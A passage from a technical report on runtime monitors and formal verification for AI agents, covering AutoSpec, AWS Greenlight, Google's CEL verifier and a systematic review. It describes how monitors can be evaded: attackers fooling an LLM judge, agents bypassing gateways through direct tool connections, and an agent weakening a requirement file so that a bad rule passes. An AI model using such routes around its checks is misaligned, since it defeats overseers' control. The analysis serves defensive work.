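Faults in a tool model often appear only when the tool runs. After every call, the monitor in He and colleagues' Soteria compares the result with the postcondition in the tool's contract. If they disagree, the monitor stops the run, because proofs that relied on that postcondition may no longer hold. The flight tool would trigger this check if it returned "seat held" where the model specified "ticket issued", but not if it returned only a booking number. The check also comes after the call, so developers would do better to try the tools in a test account before relying on any proof.

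### Learning rules from recorded runs

Once an agent is in use, people's reactions to its actions can reveal faults in the rules. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, use runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe to revise the rules an expert wrote. AutoSpec starts with those rules and a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each domain, such as "reads a password file" or "deletes something". It then repeats four steps:

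1. It applies the current rules to the labelled runs and collects the mistakes. A false alarm means that a rule is too broad, and a missed unsafe run means that the rules are too narrow.
2. A program for inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, looks for the smallest combination of predicates that separates the missed unsafe runs from the false alarms.
3. AutoSpec uses those predicates to edit the rules. It can add a condition or an exception, drop a condition, or add a new rule.
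4. It tests the candidates on the labelled runs and keeps the best one if it improves on the current rules.

In the paper's example, the first rule blocks every script that makes a network call. This wrongly blocks nine scripts that install software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. In the next round it finds a script that steals passwords by a route the rule doesn't recognise, and it adds a second rule. The result is

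(network_call ∧ ¬package_manager) ∨ (reads_credentials ∧ external_host)

AutoSpec compares candidates mainly by their F1 score,

F1 = 2 · caught / (2 · caught + false alarms + missed)

where "caught" is the number of unsafe runs that the rules flag. The score treats a missed theft and a needless interruption as equally bad. A shop that fears theft more would need to give missed runs more weight.

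Ma and colleagues used 191 runs of a coding agent and 100 of a simulated household robot. They compared AutoSpec with the original expert rules, taken from AgentSpec, and with a language model that saw five examples of each kind:

| Method | Coding: false alarms / missed | Coding: F1 | Household: false alarms / missed | Household: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 31 / 1 | 0.698 | 0 / 35 | 0.493 |
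| Language model | 0 / 12 | 0.813 | 9 / 4 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec | 2 / 0 | 0.980 | 4 / 3 | 0.933 |

The paper describes these as results on runs that AutoSpec had not learned from. But the household counts include all 52 unsafe runs in the data, which would leave none to learn from. The coding figures are also inconsistent, since the other two methods' results imply 38 unsafe runs and AutoSpec's imply 48. A separate experiment gives a better idea of AutoSpec's performance. AutoSpec learned from 70% of the runs and, on the other 30%, had an F1 of 0.957 for coding and 0.842 for the household robot.

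Even the 0.957 may be too favourable. A language model generated the safe coding runs and was told to avoid actions that would trigger the security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from those predicates, so the safe and unsafe runs were easier to separate than they would be in real use.

Ten practitioners compared AutoSpec's rules with the language model's explanations and preferred the rules in 101 of 120 comparisons, with 19 ties. They found the rules much easier to modify. The study did not test whether they would notice a faulty rule.

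A learned rule can only be as good as its labels and predicates. If reviewers look at one refund at a time, they may label each of five $40 refunds as safe, and those labels would give AutoSpec no basis for limiting the number. Checking that travel dates match would require a predicate that compares two bookings. Exceptions are particularly risky because they loosen a rule on the basis of a few harmless cases. The exception in the example would help an attacker who hid a malicious download in a package installation. A person should therefore review each new exception, and the shop should repeat its adversarial tests on the revised rules.

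### How far formal guarantees can reach

These difficulties are part of a larger dispute about formal guarantees for AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose seeking such guarantees with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such methods will not give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world.

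One premise is that people can build a good enough world model. Dickson objects that proofs concern symbols and that the gravest threats involve systems, such as human biology, that are too complex to model and measure in the necessary detail. Dalrymple and colleagues already state their guarantee relative to the model, and a model can include uncertainty, but a probability calculated from a wrong model may also be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues, writing two years later, accept the basic objection that a proof connects a system to a model of it but never connects the model to the world. They respond by choosing tools whose effects are easy to bound. A payment service can enforce a spending limit, so a model of it can be accurate about money, but no comparable model exists of how a refused refund will affect a customer in financial trouble.

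The ambitious case also requires the deployed system to be the one the proof covers. Dickson argues that a physical machine cannot come with a certificate the way a program can come with a proof, because somebody has to inspect the machine and keep inspecting it. For an agent that acts only through software, the parties can verify which program controls the tools, but they still depend on outside companies, such as an airline that may change its booking system overnight.

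The verifier has to find or check proofs with an acceptable amount of effort. Ciliberto and colleagues expect AI to remove much of the effort that writing specifications and proofs has historically required. Easier proofs would make it practical to verify more detailed contracts, but would not help with a clause that nobody thought to write.

The specification is the hardest premise to defend for agents that deal with people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) compares this difficulty to one that economists have long studied in contracts between people. These contracts are almost always incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee every situation, describe it precisely or prove to a court that it occurred. The contracts still work because laws, customs and shared expectations fill the gaps. In one example, a robot rewarded for carrying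 boxes knocks over a vase in its path, whereas a human worker would walk around the vase even though no employment contract mentions it.

A human travel agent would match the flight to the hotel without being told, but a program that checks formulas does not add such implied terms. Gaps in the contract can also do more harm when an agent pursues a goal within it, because the agent may find outcomes that satisfy the clauses but defeat their purpose. A travel agency that earns commission, for example, has a reason to look for such outcomes.

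An incomplete formal contract can still be useful, for example by protecting the family's budget. But the incompleteness argument suggests that the parties should agree on what happens in cases the clauses don't cover. The contract could send unusual cases to a person. Ciliberto and colleagues also suggest recording who is responsible for each remaining assumption, and using deposits or insurance to cover losses. These arrangements compensate the family after a failure but do not prevent it.

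### Which clauses can become formulas

Some requirements lose almost nothing when somebody formalises them, while others lose most of their meaning:

| Kind of clause | Example | What the author must settle | What the formula may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | Refunds total at most $42 per order | Fees, currencies and the period covered | Charges that the tool does not report |
| Order of actions | Approval comes before the refund | Which approval belongs to which refund | An approval that the policy service should not have given |
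| Data flow | The refund amount comes from the order record | What counts as "comes from" | Influence through the model's own reasoning |
| Honesty | The agent does not mislead customers | Which statements to compare with which records | True statements that create a false impression |
| Fairness | Similar customers receive similar treatment | Which customers are similar, and which differences are acceptable | Unfairness that the chosen measure ignores |
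| Harm | The agent does not make a vulnerable customer's situation worse | Who is vulnerable, and what counts as harm | Anything outside the listed cases |

Monitors and proofs suit the first two kinds well because the facts are in tool calls and databases. Data flow is harder to check when information passes through a language model. If an agent reads an email and then chooses a hotel, the email may have influenced the choice without any of its words appearing in the booking. A rule that looks only for copied text would miss that influence, while a strict rule that treats everything the agent writes after reading the email as untrusted would block much of the agent's work.

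A program can check parts of the last three kinds. It can compare a refund amount in a chat message with the amount in the database, or compare refund rates for two groups over many sessions. Neither test covers everything people mean by honesty or fairness. For the rest, the parties can appoint a language model as judge, like the expert in the travel contract. The clause then has an exact meaning, because "suitable" means that this model with this prompt gave a rating of at least 7.

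Using a language model as a judge brings in requirements that the contract would otherwise leave out, and the household robot results suggest that this can help. In those tests, the expert rules missed 35 of the 52 unsafe runs, while the language model missed four. But the model also raised nine false alarms where the rules raised none, and in the coding tests it missed 12 unsafe runs where the rules missed one. A judge therefore seems most useful where the available predicates describe the danger poorly.

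The parties also lose some assurance, because a proof can establish that the judge approved a hotel but not that the hotel is good. If the provider replaces the model, the clause's meaning changes although its text stays the same. The shop can estimate the judge's error rate from cases that people have labelled, but attackers may seek out the cases it gets wrong.

The harm from a mistaken judge depends on its position in the formula. Compare two refund rules:

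amount ≤ 42 ∧ judge_approves

amount ≤ 42 ∨ judge_confirms_damage

Under the first rule, a customer who fools the judge can still get at most $42. Under the second, the same customer can get a refund of any size. A judge that can only add restrictions leaves the proven limit intact, although its mistakes may deny customers money they are owed. If the shop wants the judge to grant exceptions, it can cap them with a second limit that the judge cannot change:

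amount ≤ 42 ∨ (judge_confirms_damage ∧ amount ≤ 100)

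## Deployed products and the systematic review of published studies

Amazon has offered a monitor for rules like the shop's refund limit since December 2025, when it launched Policy in AgentCore. Its own example is a rule that blocks every refund above $1,000. A user writes the rule in ordinary English, and it is translated into Cedar, a policy language. A gateway between the agent and its tools then checks each call against the rule within milliseconds. Once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that the policy doesn't allow. Amazon promises this only for tool calls that go through the gateway, so an agent with its own connection to the payment service could still issue refunds above the limit.

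### AWS Greenlight

On 1 December 2026 AWS opened a preview of Greenlight, a service that also helps to write the rules and looks for faults in them. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, it works in four steps:

1. The agent starts with no access to tools or network destinations, and the team decides which to allow. The team also chooses documents, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, from which a language model drafts rules.
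2. Automated reasoning, the kind of search that solvers carry out on access rules, looks for rules that conflict and for paths to resources the agent should not reach. The team can see which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block.
3. The team approves the rules, and the service installs them in the AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both are outside the agent's own software, so the agent cannot edit the rules.
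4. The team supplies records of recent activity. Greenlight proposes changes based on them, and people decide whether to accept.

The last step needs careful reviewers, because a log records what agents did, which may not be what they should have done. If an agent has paid refunds without approval for a month and nobody has noticed, a rule inferred from that month's log may permit unapproved refunds.

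In an interview reported in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, said that a proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. He called Greenlight one tool among several and declined to estimate how much work it takes to turn a company's policies into rules. The software can reveal that the legal and finance departments want incompatible things, but people have to settle the dispute.

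AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made a stronger claim on stage. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes him as saying that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. An agent cannot break a specified rule if every relevant call passes through the monitor and the monitor's facts are correct. But the proof does not rule out misinterpretation, because a language model drafts the rules and can mistranslate them before the proof begins.

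Garman also argued that an agent that decides correctly 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of making 1,000 independent decisions without an error. But a monitor removes only errors that break a rule. If half the agent's errors break a rule, and the agent recovers from every block, the chance of an error-free run rises to about 61%.

The airline examples at the launch show how much depends on the form of a rule. Bice's was that an agent must never leave a passenger stranded. In logic this becomes

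G(flight cancelled → F rebooked)

which is a liveness property. A monitor can refuse a bad rebooking, but the passenger is then still stranded.

In *AWS re:Invent*, Goldstuck quotes Garman's example of a family of four who must all end up on the same new flight. Whether a monitor can enforce this depends on the booking tool. If the tool rebooks one passenger per call, a clause requiring the family to be on the same flight at all times blocks the first call, because that call moves one passenger before the other three. A weaker clause could require each later booking to match the first, but the agent might then book three seats and find the flight full. A tool that rebooks all four in one call avoids both problems, because the monitor can compare their flight numbers before the call runs.

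### Google's verifier for rules that agents write

Coding agents now write access rules as well as being subject to them. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduced a verifier in August for rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions that developers embed in other software. One use is deciding which programs may run on a cluster of servers. Google's worry is that an agent may fit a rule to the existing tests and get other inputs wrong. The verifier translates the rule into a formula and passes it to Z3, the solver that also checks Soteria's plans. It answers three kinds of question:

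| Question | Google's example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Do two versions of a rule always agree? | The original allows ports 80 and 443, both only in production. The rewritten version has lost a pair of brackets. | Port 443 outside production |
| Is a condition true for every input? | Every port number is above 1024 or at most 80. | Port 81 |
| Does a rule respect a stated requirement? | Nothing runs without an administrator or an approval. | A privileged program in production with neither |

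In the third example, the rule lets a program run if it is privileged and in production, if an administrator requested it, or if it has approval. The most sensitive programs therefore run without anyone's consent. A test suite containing only approved programs would miss this.

The verifier returns "Inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a custom function that it does not model. Google states that every violation the verifier reports is real. A "Verified" verdict may be weaker for nested data, such as lists inside lists, because the developer can limit the search depth to save time. The verifier could then miss a counterexample below that depth.

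None of this shows how an agent behaves, because the verifier checks only the text of a rule. The agent that wrote the rule may still misuse its other tools in ways the rule doesn't cover. In Google's example, the requirement is in the same file as the rule, so an agent with permission to edit that file could make a bad rule pass by weakening the requirement. Ciliberto and colleagues prevented the agent from changing the statement to be proved for the same reason, and a team using CEL could store its requirements where only people can change them.

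### What companies plan and what anyone has measured

The description of how Greenlight works comes from AWS, mostly through journalists who covered the launch. Help Net Security reports features and customers' intentions but no results. The preview opened so recently that any count of violations or wrong refusals would cover only a few days.

The customers describe future plans. LoanLogics, which sells technology for auditing mortgages, wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. Delta Air Lines intends to use Greenlight for rebooking. Delta helped develop the service, but its agents currently work under human supervision, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*. Delta says it has already built its own safeguard, a switch that cuts off traffic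 to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. This limits how long a bad agent can run, but a contract is meant to stop even the first bad call.

Most of the figures published for deployed products were not measured in live use. Meta runs a set of safeguards called LlamaFirewall in production, but the result that Dantas and colleagues cite for it in their review, a 90% reduction in successful attacks to a rate of 1.75%, comes from the AgentDojo benchmark. AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" for a related product in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). That figure is a best case, and the product checks the text of a model's answers against a policy but does not control tool calls.

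One reason for the lack of field data may be that few companies can monitor their agents. Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles* (2026) reports a survey by SAP LeanIX, which sells software for managing company IT. In it, 98% of the organisations surveyed had deployed agents or planned to, but only 17% could see how their agents performed and whether they followed the rules. SAP LeanIX has a commercial interest in such a finding, but if it is roughly right, most of these companies could not produce a violation count.

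PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI’s Hallucinations* describes an incident in which Air Canada's chatbot told a traveller that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim part of the bereavement discount back later. The airline refused to pay, and the traveller sued and won. The chatbot was not an agent working under a contract, but the case shows a gap in contracts on tool calls. The harm came from a statement in a chat, so a monitor on the refund tool would have had nothing to block.

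A single case from a deployed product is more convincing evidence that a danger is real than an experiment with invented customers, though it cannot show how common the danger is. Field records can also reveal that a tool no longer matches the model a proof relies on.

### How the systematic review graded the evidence

Dantas and colleagues systematically reviewed the published studies. They followed PRISMA 2020, a reporting standard from medicine that requires reviewers to account for each stage of their search. In May 2026 they ran eight search strings on six databases and found 71 separate records. They rejected 24 on the title or abstract and nine more after reading the full text, which left 38 studies, 23 of them peer-reviewed. They judged six studies to have a low risk of bias, 14 a moderate risk and 12 a high one. The other six, which included surveys, had no results to judge.

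They then rated nine claims with GRADE, a scheme that medical researchers use to express how far a body of evidence can be trusted. A claim starts at High and drops one level, to Moderate, Low and finally Very Low, for each of four problems:

- The studies have limitations, such as unreleased code or results from a single family of models.
- Independent studies disagree.
- The test conditions differ materially from real deployment.
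- The figure is imprecise, for example because it comes from one study.

| Claim | Support | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | One benchmark, 16 agents | Moderate |
| Over 90% of models' temporal formulas are syntactically valid | At least four studies | Moderate |
| Models translate 24.8% to 34.2% of planning problems correctly | One benchmark | Very Low |
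| Runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains | Two studies | Very Low |
| Graph checks find structural defects in under a second | One study | Very Low |
| Probabilistic monitors warn up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | One study | Very Low |
| Enforcement reduces safe success (the verifier tax) | One study | Very Low |
| Plans improve by about 20% when a model criticises its own work | One study | Very Low |
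| 86% of proofs succeed when a model writes code in Dafny | One study | Very Low |

Dantas and colleagues use the verifier tax as their worked example. The claim's rating drops one level for study limitations, because Sah and colleagues released a single benchmark configuration and gave no confidence interval for the main figures. It drops another because all the tasks were simulated customer-service transactions, and a third because only one study supports the claim. This takes the rating from High to Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

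Under the same steps, the claim's grade would rise to Moderate if a second laboratory repeated the experiment with more models and reported confidence intervals, and the results agreed. The artificial setting would then be the only reason to lower the grade. A test in conditions close to real deployment could raise it to High.

GRADE assesses how well studies support a claim that has already been worded, so the wording needs a separate check. The verifier-tax claim asserts a reduction that Sah and colleagues' figures do not show. Replicating those figures exactly would raise the claim's certainty rating even though the figures contradict it.

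The scheme also suits some claims better than others. All seven Very Low claims lost three levels on the same three grounds, so the grades don't distinguish between them. Yet full conformance under a monitor such as Agent-C follows from its design if its assumptions hold, so checking whether other companies' systems meet those assumptions would add much more than repeating the benchmark elsewhere. The 60% claim is rated Moderate although its benchmark dates from 2024, and the grade doesn't account for models released since.

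A review can still reveal gaps that individual papers do not, even when each paper looks complete by its own standard. Dantas and colleagues compared seven systems for verification and enforcement and found that Agent-C only partly addressed whether the credentials an agent supplies are genuine, while the other six did not address it at all. This shared gap matters because invented identifiers appeared in Sah and colleagues' experiment.

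### Weaknesses of the review

One person selected the studies. Dantas and colleagues did not keep the individual screening records or the number of hits per database, so nobody can retrace the selection. They also did not register their plan in advance.

In September 2026 they repeated the search to test the screening. This time it returned 37 records, and three of the authors judged each by title and abstract. They agreed unanimously on 32. They summarise agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance:

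κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The first reviewer and one colleague agreed on 89.2% of the records. Their kappa of 0.77 implies that they would have agreed on about 53% by chance, since (0.892 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.77. For all three raters, kappa was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.96. These are good scores, but the two additional raters were co-authors, and nobody repeated the full-text screening or data extraction.

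The repeated search found only 13 of the original 38 studies, and all three raters now judged three of those 13 to be out of scope. Those three are among the four studies cited for the claim about syntactically valid formulas, so one of the review's two Moderate ratings rests largely on studies that its own authors would exclude under their written criteria.

All three raters accepted eleven records that were missing from the review. Ten of them had appeared before the original search began, so the review contained half of the 20 accepted records that the first search could have found. This is a rough guide to how much it missed, since both searches used the same strings. One of the missing papers is Koohestani's *AgentGuard*, even though "AgentGuard" is a word in one of the search strings. Dantas and colleagues report these omissions and did not add the papers afterwards, because that would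 have broken their protocol.

Some of the review's errors are about what the studies report. The review repeats the figure that AgentSpec stops over 90% of risky programs, which holds only if two categories are left out. It recommends probabilistic monitoring partly because 15.84 seconds of warning gives a human supervisor time to act, but some of ProbGuard's warnings came less than a second ahead. It also concludes that no included study reports how enforcement affects the time a task takes, but Kamath and colleagues report this for Agent-C. A second person extracting the data might have caught all three errors.

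The review leaves out companies' internal systems, and its search closed in May 2026. Its 38 studies do not include ContrAgent or Soteria, and Greenlight did not yet exist. Dantas and colleagues also could not check for publication bias, the tendency of researchers to publish successes more often than failures.

### Reporting that would make results comparable

Dantas and colleagues propose that every evaluation report three numbers from the same tasks:

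- C, the share of a deployment's safety requirements that the rule language can express
- SSR, the safe success rate
- L, the delay that checking adds

They advise against merging the three into one score. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one. Suppose the shop is choosing between three monitors:

| Monitor | C | SSR | L |
|---|---|---|---|
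| A | 90% | 60% | 500 ms |
| B | 90% | 55% | 1 ms |
| C | 70% | 58% | 600 ms |

Monitor A dominates monitor C, so the shop can discard C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so the rule is to choose the one with the higher SSR among those with acceptable delay and coverage. The shop should choose B if it can tolerate a delay of only 100 milliseconds, and A if it can tolerate a full second. Dantas and colleagues found no study that reports SSR, delay and coverage consistently enough to apply this rule.

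The difference between A and B would also need a confidence interval. The airline part of τ-bench, which several of the monitor experiments used, has 50 tasks. If an agent completes 30 of them safely, its rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 370 tasks. Comparing two monitors on identical tasks is more precise, provided the researchers publish the outcome of each task, not just the averages. They also need to name the exact model version and its settings, and release the rules, because a monitor's score depends on the rules as much as on the software.

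Live systems need different figures. A monitor's log records how many actions it blocked, but not which blocks were mistakes or which violations it let through, so people have to review samples of both blocked and permitted actions. Bice used 100,000 rebookings a day to illustrate an airline's scale. Suppose a monitor blocks 2,000 of them, and reviewers check a random sample of 200 blocked rebookings and find 20 that should have gone ahead. The airline is then wrongly refusing about 200 rebookings a day, with a plausible range of roughly 130 to 300. If reviewers found no violations in a sample of permitted rebookings, that would only put an upper limit on the number that get through.
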